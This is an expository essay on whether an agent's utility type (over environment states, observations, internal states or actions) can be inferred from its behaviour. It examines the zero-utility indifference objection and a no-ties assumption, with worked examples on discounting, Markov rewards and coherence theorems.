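# Inferring an agent's utility function by assuming it has no ties between trajectories

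## The inference problem and the objection from indifference

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about. An agent that maximises the function picks whichever option leads to the highest number, or to the highest average number when chance is involved. Economists and computer scientists often try to infer the function from the agent's choices. Economists call this revealed preference, and machine learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning. A long-known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning is that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

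A more modest version of the problem is to infer only what the utility function is about. Suppose an observer watches a robot carry cups from a table to a sink every evening. The robot may care about where the cups are, the picture from its camera, which shows a clear table afterwards, a memory register that flips to "done", or the carrying movements themselves. Any of these would lead it to carry the cups to the sink, so the observer can tell them apart only when circumstances change. If someone hangs a photograph of a clear table in front of the camera, a robot that cares about the picture can stop work, while one that cares about the cups still has reason to move them.

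An agent that cares about nothing could also carry the cups, since it wouldn't prefer any other course of action. This possibility rules out even the modest inference. One way around it, proposed in a short exchange of comments in 2021, is to assume that the agent is never indifferent between two different trajectories.

### Trajectories and utility types

The exchange took place in the comments on *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021), a post by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. Xu and Hubinger assume a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment (hence "Cartesian", after Descartes' division of mind from matter). They distinguish four things: environment states, the agent's internal states (such as the contents of its memory), actions that pass from the agent to the environment, and observations that pass from the environment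 to the agent.

A Cartesian world model consists of four sets (environment states, internal states, actions and observations) and three maps between them. At each step the environment is in some state e, the agent is in some internal state i, and the agent picks an action a. The map *execute* takes e and a and gives the probabilities of the next environment state. The map *observe* gives the probabilities of what the agent then sees, and *orient* combines the new observation with i to give the probabilities of the next internal state. The agent supplies a fourth map, *decide*, from internal states to actions. Xu and Hubinger adapted the model from the partially observable Markov decision process, which is the standard model in reinforcement learning of an agent that acts step by step on incomplete information, by removing the reward function and discount rate and adding the internal states.

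Every step leaves a record c = (e, i, a, o) of one environment state, one internal state, one action and one observation. The complete sequence of these records is a trajectory: one full course of events from beginning to end. The utility function gives a number to each record, and the number may vary with the time t, so that a trajectory as a whole is worth

U(c₀, 0) + U(c₁, 1) + U(c₂, 2) + …

and the agent maximises the expected value of this sum. The function need not depend on the whole record. The part on which it does depend is its utility type: environment states, internal states, actions, observations, or some combination of these.

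Two of the post's examples have very different types. The paperclip maximizer acts on the world through a computer. Its observations are all the images that a 1080 by 1920 monitor can display, its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, and its environment states are all the ways the universe could be. Its utility at each step is the number of paperclips in the environment state, so the keys it presses and the images it sees matter only as means to making paperclips. Twitch-bot has no sensors and no memory, so it has one empty observation and one empty internal state. Its two actions are twitching and not twitching, and it gets utility 1 for twitching at time 0 and 0 for everything else. Because it has only one internal state, its *decide* map can hold only one action, and the optimal one is to twitch.

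The scheme also applies to people. Someone who would happily enter an experience machine has a utility function over observations, someone who values only their own pleasure has one over internal states, and a utilitarian who also accepts some absolute prohibitions has one over both environment states and actions. *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work* (2023), a survey of the field, found nothing groundbreaking in the post but found the taxonomy clarifying, and the survey's author now usually notes which type people are assuming when they talk about utility functions. That seems fair. The four types are easy to understand, and much of the difficulty is in finding out which one an agent has.

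### What behaviour leaves open

Xu and Hubinger are mostly pessimistic about inferring an agent's utility function from observation. To an outside observer, an agent is a list of the actions it would take given various observations and internal states, and under reasonable assumptions many types of utility function yield the same list. They illustrate this with Alice, a person whose utility function is over the environment.

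Alice learns about the world only through observation, so some utility function over observations would lead her to act in just the same way. Such a function is consistent even with her refusal to enter a perfect virtual reality, which seems to show that she cares about the real world, if it gives an extremely low value to the observation of entering the simulation. A function over internal states can also match her behaviour. Alice does not take drugs to alter her internal state directly, but the function can give a very low value to the state of having decided to take them. Alice would also give her life for someone she loves, and a function over internal states and actions together can assign immense utility to saving that person while believing them to be in danger. The post excludes only a function over actions alone, on the ground that Alice takes different actions at different times.

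Each of the three redescriptions adds an exception for the act that seemed to count against it. The environment-based description needs no such exception, so Xu and Hubinger call it the natural one. They propose that an observer guess an agent's type by asking which description is simplest, but concede that they do not yet have the notion of complexity this requires. The proposal also fails to settle one of their own cases. In a thermostat each observation corresponds to exactly one internal state, so the observation-based and internal-based descriptions are equally simple. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* considers a similar remedy for a similar problem. Every policy (a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, including those that never arise) is optimal for some reward function over states and actions, so one could reserve the word "coherent" for policies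 that are optimal for a simple reward function. In both cases the preference for simplicity comes from the observer, not from the behaviour.

The problem is worst when utility may depend on the whole trajectory. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo describes a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller's utility function is over places, the journey looks like a mistake, because the traveller has spent $150 to end up back at the start. If it is over trajectories, the traveller may just like making round trips. Ngo credits Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, with the general point that whatever choices an agent has made, some utility function gives the highest value to exactly those trajectories that contain them. AI Impacts' *What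 do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise notes that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above all others.

Such tailor-made functions need a detailed domain, which is the set of things to which the function assigns values. A function that depends on less has less room for exceptions, so an observer may be able to infer something about it from the agent's behaviour. Xu and Hubinger accordingly claim that some sequences of actions rule out some utility types, for example when an agent keeps toggling the only switch in its world or repeats the same loop of internal states. In support, they cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory, which shows that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy four consistency conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function.

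### The objection and the reply

One commenter under the post replied that the argument does not seem to work, because the zero utility function makes everything optimal. If every record has utility 0, then every trajectory has utility 0 and every action has an expected utility of 0. Whatever the agent does therefore maximises expected utility, so an agent with this utility function could have produced any sequence of actions that an observer might record. The same is true of any function that gives all trajectories the same total utility.

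The objection is more damaging to the claim about types than the tailor-made functions are. To rule out environment-based utility, an observer has to show that no function over environment states fits what the agent did, but a function that gives 0 to every environment state always fits. The same is true for actions, observations and internal states, so the observer can never rule out any type. Preferring simpler functions does not obviously help, since few functions are simpler than a constant one. Before regular behaviour could count against indifference, the observer would need a further assumption about how an indifferent agent chooses, such as that it chooses at random.

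*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* explicitly sets aside the case of total indifference. It considers an agent that values only the state of the world at some final time, and notes that if all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal and the problem is trivial.

The same comment suggests, however, that someone who knew the agent's full set of optimal policies could start to rule out types. Suppose a world contains one lamp and an agent with two internal states, calm and agitated. An observer sees the agent switch the lamp on when calm and off when agitated. If the agent's utility function assigns a fixed number to each lamp state, whatever the agent's mood, it cannot make "on" strictly better in one mood and strictly worse in the other. It can make the two equal, though, and then both choices are optimal. The observer cannot tell from the record whether switching the lamp on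 was better than switching it off or only equally good.

The set of optimal policies would show whether the agent is indifferent. If no optimal policy leaves the lamp off when the agent is calm, and none leaves it on when the agent is agitated, then the agent has strict and opposite preferences in the two moods, and its utility function must depend on something besides the lamp. If the agent is indifferent, every policy is optimal. But an observer sees only trajectories, and a trajectory contains one action for each situation that came up. It omits the other actions the agent would have been equally willing to take there, and everything it would have done in situations that never arose.

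The commenter who replied in the thread accepted the objection and proposed repairing the argument with the extra premise that "every trajectory has a unique utility (that is, your preferences are a total ordering)". The commenter thought the argument would still work with this premise. This is plausible because, if no two trajectories have the same utility, the one that a utility-maximising agent chooses from a pair must be strictly better. A single observed choice then reveals a strict preference, which the observer would otherwise need the set of optimal policies to infer. But the comment does not work this out, and is best read as a conjecture about how the proof would go.

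The reply's premise also extends an assumption in the post's footnotes to all trajectories at once. In those footnotes, Xu and Hubinger acknowledge that two actions, or the two states of the switch, could have equal utility. They assume that this does not happen because it has "measure 0", meaning roughly that numbers drawn at random from a continuous range almost never coincide.

The commenter said they did not know how realistic the no-ties assumption is. They guessed that it is plausible for a complex utility function over a relatively impoverished domain, such as observations or actions, and probably false for a simple utility function over world states. The comment gives no argument for this guess, and whether it is right is a separate question from what would follow from the assumption.

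### Ties and orders

On one common reading, a "total ordering" allows ties, so assuming one would not answer the objection. Two different members of the domain are tied if they have equal utility, so that the agent is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent ranks coffee, tea and water. Its ranking is a total preorder, which allows ties, if at least one of any two drinks is at least as good as the other and the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if coffee is at least as good as tea and tea is at least as good as water, then coffee is at least as good as water. The ranking is a strict total order if, in addition, one of any two different drinks is strictly better.

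| Utility of coffee, tea, water | Ties | Total preorder? | Strict total order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | none | yes | yes |
| 2, 1, 1 | tea and water | yes | no |
| 0, 0, 0 | all three drinks | yes | no |

There are thirteen total preorders over three drinks, six of them strict. Suppose an observer offers the agent each pair in turn, and it chooses coffee over tea, tea over water, and coffee over water. If ties are impossible, the only ranking that fits is coffee, then tea, then water. If ties are possible, three more rankings fit, in which coffee ties with tea, tea ties with water, or all three tie. The last of these is the bottom row of the table, where the agent is indifferent between the drinks. Indifference would fit any other set of choices too.

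The zero utility function in the bottom row gives a total preorder, as does every utility function, because any two real numbers can be compared. Assuming that preferences form a total preorder would therefore exclude no utility functions, and the objection would stand. The reply must mean a strict total order, which is equivalent to its other wording, a unique utility for every trajectory.

If no two trajectories can have the same utility, the zero function is ruled out in any world with more than one possible trajectory. The tailor-made functions remain, because a function can rank the observed trajectory highest and give each of the others a different utility.

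## Stating the no-ties assumption, and the utility functions that cannot satisfy it

The assumption that no two trajectories have the same utility has at least four versions, which differ in what must have distinct utilities. Only one is much use to an observer who wants to learn what an agent's utility function is about. Several familiar kinds of utility function cannot satisfy that version, because the way they combine values over time forces ties.

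### Four versions

Suppose an agent controls a lamp for two evenings. Each evening it presses the left button, the right button or neither. Either button lights the lamp for that evening, and otherwise the lamp stays dark. If nothing else varies, there are nine possible trajectories (three options on each of two evenings) but only four lamp histories: lit on both evenings, only the first, only the second, or neither. Suppose also that the agent's utility function depends only on the lamp history.

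| Version | Assumption | In the lamp example |
|---|---|---|
| Full-trajectory | Any two different trajectories have different utilities | Nine different utilities |
| Type-relative | Any two trajectories that differ in the part the function reads have different utilities | Four different utilities, one for each lamp history |
| Single-step | Any two different states (or actions, or whatever else the function reads) have different values at a single step | A lit lamp and a dark lamp have different values |
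| Best-outcome | Each decision problem has one best outcome, where outcomes count as the same if they agree in the part the function reads | One lamp history is the best of those the agent can bring about |

The full-trajectory version implies the type-relative version, which implies the best-outcome version if nothing is random and the agent has finitely many options. Each course of action then leads to one trajectory, and only one lamp history has the highest available utility.

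There may still be several ways to reach that history, such as pressing left or pressing right, and several optimal policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a world with two states, one of which the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in the unreachable state have the same value under every reward function. An observer can therefore hope for at most a unique best outcome.

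For a time-independent utility, which gives a state or action the same value at every time, the type-relative version also implies the single-step version. If a lit lamp and a dark lamp had the same value, two lit evenings would tie with two dark ones, although the lamp histories differ. When values vary with time, the single-step version must be stated separately for each time. Twitch-bot, which values twitching only at time 0, satisfies it only at that time.

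The single-step version implies neither the type-relative nor the best-outcome version. Suppose a lit evening is worth 1, a dark evening is worth 0, and the lamp's battery lasts for one evening. The agent can light the lamp on the first evening or the second. Both histories total 1, so they tie, and both are best.

With a full battery, the same agent has a unique best outcome, two lit evenings, but the two histories with one lit evening still tie. So a unique best outcome in one problem shows little about ties elsewhere. The best-outcome version of the assumption is equivalent to the type-relative version only if it holds for every possible choice between two histories.

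The two footnotes in which Xu and Hubinger set ties aside use weaker versions of the assumption than the one about whole trajectories. The footnote about actions rules out only a tie for the best action, which is the best-outcome version. The footnote about the switch rules out only a tie between its two states, which is the single-step version.

### Which version an observer can use

Read literally, the commenter's premise is the full-trajectory version of the assumption. Pressing left and pressing right have the same effect on the lamp, so any utility function that depends only on the lamp gives them the same utility. Such a function assigns at most four different utilities to the nine trajectories, so it must have ties. The full-trajectory version therefore excludes every such function before the agent has pressed anything. This begs the question, because the observer was trying to find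 out whether the agent cares only about the lamp.

Ties also occur whenever two trajectories match in the part a utility function depends on but differ elsewhere. A function over observations cannot distinguish two trajectories that look the same through the agent's camera. Functions over actions can often avoid ties, because when the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the sequence of actions determines the rest of the trajectory. In the lamp example, a function over actions can easily give nine different utilities. An observer who made the full-trajectory assumption there would conclude, whatever the agent did, that it cares about which buttons it presses.

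The commenter probably meant the type-relative version. They guessed that a complex utility function over observations would give every trajectory a different utility, which can only be true if trajectories with the same observations count as one.

The type-relative version is usable because it makes the same kind of assumption about each type. To test whether an agent cares only about the environment, the observer assumes that different sequences of environment states have different utilities. To test whether it cares only about its observations, the observer assumes the same of sequences of observations. But a choice reveals a strict preference only if the options differ in the part under test. An agent that always presses the left button may like the left button, or it may care only about the lamp and press left only because it has to press something.

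The type-relative version also allows indifference when trajectories do not differ in the inputs to the utility function. Twitch-bot has only one possible observation, so any utility function over its observations gives every trajectory of a given length the same utility. Such a function satisfies the assumption trivially, and every action is optimal under it.

The observer must also decide what the function takes as input before looking at its values. Otherwise one could argue that the zero function takes no input, so it has no two different inputs to tie, and the objection from indifference would return. The safest course is to use the utility types as Xu and Hubinger define them. A function over environment states must then assign different values to any two different sequences of environment states.

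### Ties from ignoring the path and the order

Some utility functions violate the type-relative version of the assumption no matter what numbers they contain. The simplest ignore most of the information their type allows them to use, such as a function over environment states that depends only on the first and last states. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) calls such preferences path-oblivious. Its examples are chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, where only the result matters, as opposed to gymnastics and diving, where the manner of the performance also counts. If preferences are path-oblivious, any two trajectories with the same first and last states tie.

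A utility function that depends on every step can also force ties if it only adds up the values of the steps. Suppose an agent has ten actions and acts for five steps, and its utility is the undiscounted sum of a fixed value for each action. It can produce 10⁵ = 100,000 different sequences. The sum depends only on how often each action occurs, and there are 2,002 ways to divide five steps among ten actions (the number of ways to choose 5 things from 14), so there are at most 2,002 different totals. Any five different actions have the same total in all 120 possible orders, and only the ten sequences that repeat a single action can have a total that no other sequence shares. If the values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the only possible totals are the 46 whole numbers from 5 to 50.

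The problem is often milder for functions over states, since it may be impossible to visit the same states in a different order, but it can still occur. For example, a robot might leave its charging dock, tour the kitchen, return, tour the hall and return again. If it toured the hall first, it would make the same moves in a different order, so any undiscounted sum over its moves would be the same.

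Values that vary with time can remove these ties. Suppose the ten actions are numbered from 0 to 9, and action k is worth k at the last step, 10k at the step before, 100k at the step before that, and so on. The total is then a five-digit number whose digits are the actions in order, so all 100,000 sequences have different totals. This function satisfies the type-relative version, but only because an action at one step counts ten times as much as the same action at the next.

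### Ties from discounting

A discount factor γ also makes early steps count for more than later ones. It breaks the tie in the battery example, because a lit first evening is worth 1 and a lit second evening only γ. But it can create new ties. If each step brings a reward of 0 or 1, a reward at step 1 is worth 1, and rewards at steps 2 and 3 are together worth γ + γ². These are equal when γ is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618. An agent with this discount factor is indifferent between having the lamp lit only on the first evening and having it lit only on the next two.

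If the number of steps is fixed, only finitely many discount factors γ produce a tie like this. Subtracting one total from the other gives a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. There are finitely many such polynomials, and each has finitely many roots.

If the sequence of rewards never ends, the result depends on whether γ is above or below 1/2. At the first step where two sequences of 0s and 1s differ, one gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. Discounted to that step, the second sequence can make up at most γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ) over all later steps. If γ is below 1/2, this is less than 1, so the sequence with the earlier reward always has the higher discounted total and no two different sequences tie. If γ is exactly 1/2, a reward now ties with a reward at every later step, just as 1 equals 0.999… in decimals, but such ties are rare exceptions.

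For γ between 1/2 and 1, ties are common. With γ = 0.9, for example, totals range from 0 to 10. Sequences that open with a reward can reach any total from 1 to 10, and those that open without one can reach any total from 0 to 9, so a sequence with a total of 5 can open either way. After an opening reward, the remaining steps must add 4, which is about 4.4 measured from step 2. After an opening 0, they must add 5, which is about 5.6 measured from step 2. Both figures lie between 1 and 9, so either sequence can again continue with or without a reward. Such choices keep recurring, and each doubles the number of sequences with a total of 5.

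These sums are expansions in a non-integer base, with 1/γ as the base and the rewards as the digits. Nikita Sidorov's *Almost Every Number Has a Continuum of β-Expansions* (2003) proves that for any base between 1 and 2, almost every number that has an expansion has as many expansions as there are real numbers. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have total length zero. Sidorov's *Arithmetic Dynamics* gives a second proof, showing that for almost every number, a choice between the two digits arises infinitely often.

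For γ above 0.618, every total except the smallest and the largest comes from more than one reward sequence. Komornik (2011), in *Expansions in Noninteger Bases*, attributes this result to Erdős, Horváth and Joó. Only the sequence with a reward at every step gives the largest total, so an agent that can have a reward at every step has a unique best outcome, even though almost every other outcome ties with at least one more.

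More levels of reward make the assumption harder to satisfy. *Metric Results for Numbers with Multiple q-Expansions* (Baker and Zou, 2021) notes that the same division holds for the digits 0 to M, with the boundary at base M + 1. For ten equally spaced rewards, the boundary is at γ = 1/10, which corresponds to ordinary decimals. Reinforcement learning researchers usually set γ close to 1. With such a discount factor, an agent that collects equally spaced rewards forever cannot satisfy the type-relative version of the assumption unless its world rules out most sequences of rewards.

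### Strict rankings that no sum can reproduce

One can also start from a strict ranking of trajectories and ask whether any sum of per-step rewards reproduces it. Abel and colleagues study this question using a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a reward function. The function must be Markov, meaning that the reward depends on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on anything earlier. One way for Alice to specify a task is to rank trajectories of a fixed length that begin in the same state. A reward function captures the ranking if ordering the trajectories by total discounted reward gives the same ranking.

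Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward function captures some of these rankings. Their counterexample has two states, two actions and two steps, and the good trajectories are those that use each action once. It is easier to follow as a story about a diner who eats fish or meat at lunch and again at dinner, and who wants variety. The diner ranks both mixed days above both repetitive ones. Write G for the discounted total of a day, with lunch first. Then

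G(fish, meat) + G(meat, fish) = G(fish, fish) + G(meat, meat)

because each side contains both lunch rewards and both dinner rewards exactly once. If both mixed days were better than both repetitive days, the left side would be larger than the right. Abel and colleagues' appendix adds that changing the discount factor does not help, and neither does changing the probabilities of moving between states.

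A sum of rewards can produce only eight of the 24 strict rankings of the four days, because three questions with two possible answers each determine the ranking: which dish is better at lunch, which dish is better at dinner, and which meal matters more. A diner with one of the other 16 rankings has no ties, but no sum of rewards can represent that ranking. The no-ties assumption is therefore separate from the assumption that utility is a sum, and an observer who makes both excludes two thirds of the strict rankings before seeing any meals.

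When utility is a sum of rewards, one tie can also imply another. If the diner is indifferent between fish and meat at dinner after a fish lunch, the two dinner rewards must be equal, so the diner is indifferent after a meat lunch as well.

Rankings that no reward function can capture do not seem to be rare. Abel and colleagues studied small worlds, most with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked whether some reward function makes exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such function. The experiment tested sets of policies, but the researchers expect the same to hold for rankings of trajectories.

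They also give an efficient procedure that turns the ranking into linear inequalities and solves them, either finding a suitable reward function or establishing that none exists. If the inequalities require only that each item be at least as good as the next, a reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, which is another form of the objection from indifference. Abel and colleagues therefore require a minimum gap between any two items that Alice does not rank as equal. Alice can impose this gap because she knows which items she ranks as equal, but an observer who only watches an agent has to assume which items the agent ranks as equal.

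### When preferences are sums of rewards

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh work out which preferences over trajectories take the form of a sum. They begin with the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, applied to gambles over finite trajectories. These conditions alone give each trajectory a number but don't restrict how the numbers relate to each other, so any ranking of trajectories is still possible.

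Their next condition is memorylessness. If two gambles over what happens next start from the same state, the agent's preference between them does not depend on how it reached that state. The diner who wants variety violates this condition, because the better dinner depends on what was for lunch. If preferences are memoryless, the utility of a trajectory that begins with a step t and continues with τ is

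u(t, then τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ)

where r(t) is a reward for the step and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Ordinary discounting is the special case in which every multiplier equals γ.

A plain sum requires a stronger condition, additivity. Suppose two gambles both contain, with the same probability, a trajectory or gamble that begins with the same opening. Additivity requires that replacing this opening in both gambles with another that ends in the same state never changes the preference between them, whatever else they contain. Under memorylessness, a good lunch cannot change which dinner is better, but it can make the choice of dinner matter more, and additivity rules that out too. All the multipliers can then equal 1, and utility is the sum of the rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that additivity and the four basic conditions are together necessary and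 sufficient for this.

The robot's two tours tie because the rewards are added. With multipliers, the kitchen tour may change how much the hall tour is worth, so the order can matter. An observer who models an agent's utility as a plain sum of rewards therefore assumes many ties, and cannot consistently assume that all sequences of states and actions differ in utility.

A sum of rewards can still represent preferences that depend on the past if the state includes a record of the past. If the state at dinner includes what the diner had for lunch, a preference for variety can be written as a reward for eating meat after fish or fish after meat. *Reward machines* put this record in the reward, as a small memory of what has happened so far. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of policies that reward machines can produce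 but Markov rewards cannot. In Xu and Hubinger's model, the agent's internal state can serve as the memory, so the diner could have a utility function over internal states and actions.

### Ties between gambles

So far, the agent's choices have not involved chance. When they do, an agent that maximises expected utility can be indifferent between two actions even if no two trajectories tie.

Suppose three trajectories have utilities 0, 1 and 2. A gamble with equal chances of the worst and the best has an expected utility of 1, the same as getting the middle one for certain. If one action leads to the gamble and another to the middle trajectory, both are optimal. Changing the numbers only changes which gamble ties with the middle trajectory. If the middle trajectory is worth 1.2, it ties with a gamble that gives a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst.

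Ties between gambles follow from continuity, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. It requires that for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble on the best and the worst is as good as the one in between. An expected-utility maximiser that ranks three trajectories strictly is therefore indifferent between some pairs of gambles, so the no-ties assumption can hold for trajectories but not for all gambles over them. Decision theorists use these ties to measure utility. In an example by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, the best of four outcomes gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. An outcome in between gets utility p if it ties with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

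## Ruling out kinds of utility function from observed behaviour

Xu and Hubinger doubt that behaviour usually reveals an agent's utility type, but they describe a few very small worlds in which they believe an observer can rule out some types. The simplest consists of a single switch.

### An agent that always toggles

In one example, a switch is either up or down, and at each step an agent can toggle it or do nothing. In *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, Xu and Hubinger claim that if an optimal agent always toggles the switch, its utility function cannot be defined over environment states alone.

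Suppose the agent assigns utility 1 to each step when the switch is up and 0 to each step when it is down, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and count utility from the first state after its choice. If the switch is up and the agent never toggles it, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent toggles it at every step, starting now, the switch goes down, up, down, up, and so on, and the total is 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, or about 4.74. An agent with this utility function would therefore leave the switch up.

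The same conclusion holds for other numbers. If one position is worth more than the other, toggling away from it is a mistake for any γ between 0 and 1. An agent that always toggles leaves both positions within two steps, so a time-independent utility function over the switch can fit its behaviour only if up and down have equal utility. Staying and toggling then have the same total utility, so every policy is optimal. The no-ties assumption excludes these functions, and therefore all time-independent utility functions over the environment.

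This argument needs only the single-step version of the assumption, that up and down have different values. The type-relative version would be too strong. With γ = 0.9, some different infinite sequences of switch states have the same total discounted value, whatever the agent does. An observer who assumed that such ties never occur would therefore have excluded the type before the first toggle.

A utility function over actions that assigns high utility to toggling still fits the behaviour, and so does a function over environment states and actions together. If the agent sees the switch clearly, its observations alternate as the states do, so the same argument rules out time-independent utility over observations.

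The exclusion in the switch world depends on the assumption that a trajectory's utility is a discounted sum of fixed values for its states. Xu and Hubinger credit the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem with exclusions of this kind, but the theorem contributes little here. Nothing in the switch world is random, and without chance the theorem's conditions require little more than a consistent ranking of trajectories.

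### Utility that depends on the time

But Xu and Hubinger let the values vary with time to allow for any pattern of discounting. This also allows for some ordinary preferences. For example, someone who wants light at night and darkness by day will toggle a lamp at every dusk and dawn, even if they care only about the lamp.

Suppose the observer records a run in which the switch goes up, down, up, down and so on. Consider a utility function that gives 3⁻ᵗ at step t if the switch is in the state recorded for that step, and 0 otherwise. A match is worth 1 at step 0, 1/3 at step 1, 1/9 at step 2, and so on. The recorded run matches at every step and totals 1.5. Every other run differs from it in at least one step and scores less, so the recorded run is strictly best.

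The function also has no ties. Any two different sequences of switch states first differ at some step t. Because there are only two states, exactly one of the sequences matches the record at that step, which gives it 3⁻ᵗ more utility there than the other. Matches at all later steps add up to at most half that amount, so the other sequence's total utility is always lower. The construction extends to a world with k states. At step t, the recorded state gets the number k − 1, the other states get the numbers from 0 to k − 2, one each, and all of these are divided by (k + 1)ᵗ.

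This function depends only on the environment, satisfies even the type-relative version of the no-ties assumption, and makes constant toggling optimal. The no-ties assumption is therefore not enough to establish Xu and Hubinger's claim about the switch. The observer must also either assume that utility is time-independent or learn more about the agent's policy.

A single run shows what the agent does in only one state at each time. Suppose the observer can restart the same agent, with its clock at zero and the switch down, and it again toggles at every step. In the first run, the agent's first move leads to the sequence down, up, down, … instead of the available alternative up, down, up, …. In the second run, it chooses the second sequence over the first. A utility function over environment states gives each sequence the same value in both runs, so both choices can be optimal only if the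 sequences tie. The no-ties assumption therefore rules out every utility function over the switch's states, even one whose values vary with time.

| What the observer knows | Time-independent utility over the switch | Time-dependent utility over the switch |
|---|---|---|
| One run of constant toggling | excluded | not excluded |
| The whole policy (toggle from either state at every time) | excluded | excluded |

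Without the no-ties assumption, a constant function would fit in all four cases.

An agent whose utility function never changes can still have time-dependent utility. The person with the lamp wants the same thing all year, which is light at night and darkness by day. An observer therefore can't infer time-independence from the agent having stable goals. The agent's goals may also not be stable. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo notes that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. He mentions that blackmail or brain damage could change it, though he expects a highly intelligent agent to protect its utility function from large changes.

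### Utility over whole histories

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The easiest way to prove this is to give utility 1 to the history that occurred and 0 to all others. All the histories that did not occur are then tied. One might therefore hope that banning ties would stop utility functions over histories from explaining every behaviour.

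It would not, because the powers of 3 put the recorded history first and give each of the others a different utility. A similar function fits a whole policy. Suppose the world is deterministic and the agent always has k actions. After each possible past, the function assigns k − 1 to the policy's action and the numbers from 0 to k − 2 to the other actions, then divides the numbers at step t by (k + 1)ᵗ, as before. Two histories that first differ in the action at step t share the same past until then, so they receive different numbers at that step. Later steps cannot close the gap, so every history has a different utility. Following the policy is strictly best after any past, including pasts that the policy would never lead to.

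An observer can therefore rule out kinds of utility function only by limiting what the function may depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* likewise defends coherence arguments as claims about utility over some specific part of the world.

But limiting utility to single states of the world excludes some reasonable goals. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. No single state of the world shows whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. If an observer assumes that utility is over single states and finds no utility function that fits the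 agent's behaviour, the agent may have a goal like these.

### Loops of internal states and actions

Xu and Hubinger extend the switch argument to agents that move in loops. They claim that certain loops rule out utility functions over internal states, over actions, and over the two together. They do not prove these claims, but small examples are enough to test them.

Suppose an agent's utility depends on its internal states, and it alternates between calm and agitation forever even though it could keep its internal state unchanged. If the values of these states are time-independent and there are no ties, one mood is better than the other. The agent could stay in the better mood and receive the higher value at every step, so alternating is a mistake. The same reasoning applies to longer loops, so Xu and Hubinger's claim holds in this case.

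The inference is less secure if the observer sees the loop only a few times. A runner who cares only about how they feel could stay comfortably rested, but might instead alternate between exhaustion and recovery for months to feel elated at the end of a marathon. The loop improves the runner's fitness, which is outside their mind, and this makes a better internal state available later.

For utility over actions, the claim is that an agent that ever takes two different actions cannot care about actions alone, provided that the set of available actions does not change, values are time-independent, and there are no ties. Under these conditions, an agent that cared only about actions would always have the same best action, and it would never need to take a worse action to make a better one possible.

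Xu and Hubinger also claim that a loop of (internal state, action) pairs rules out a utility function over actions. This is true only if the loop contains at least two different actions. For example, an agent might toggle a switch at every step while its mood alternates between calm and agitation. Its pairs form a loop, but it may still have a utility function over actions that ranks toggling highest.

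Both claims fail if values can vary with time. An agent that cares only about twitching at even steps and keeping still at odd steps will take different actions. For internal states, a utility function built from powers of 3 again fits any recorded loop.

The third claim, that a loop of pairs excludes utility over internal states and actions together, appears to be false even for time-independent utility without ties. Consider an agent with two moods and two actions. One action switches its mood and the other leaves it unchanged. The agent's utility at each step depends on its mood and action as follows.

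| Mood | Switch mood | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 2 |
| Agitated | 3 | 1 |

If the agent always switches, it receives 4, 3, 4, 3 and so on. With γ = 0.9 and a calm start, this totals about 35.3, while staying calm forever totals 20. Switching is the best choice in both moods for any γ, because staying earns 2 points less immediately and its effect on the next mood makes up for less than 1 of those points.

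The agent therefore loops through (calm, switch) and (agitated, switch) forever, although it could leave itself unchanged at any time. All four values are different, so the single-step version of the assumption holds. With γ = 0.2, any two different sequences of pairs have different totals, so the type-relative version holds too.

The argument about internal states does not carry over to pairs of internal state and action, because the agent can remain calm but cannot repeat the pair (calm, switch). To remain calm, it must stay, and (calm, stay) has a lower value. The claim would be correct if the agent could repeat the best pair in its loop.

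Another passage in the post supports this conclusion. Xu and Hubinger take any rule that assigns an action to each internal state, and define a utility function over internal states and actions that gives 1 for following the rule and 0 for departing from it. Every such rule, including those that produce loops, is therefore optimal for some function of this kind. Their function has ties, but small changes to its values can remove them without changing the best policy.

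### Wentworth and Lorell's theorem

The switch argument relies on two choices that imply opposite preferences. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell apply the same idea to worlds with any number of outcomes. In their setup, the agent always knows the current state of the world, and its action determines the next state with no randomness. Only the state at some final time has value in itself.

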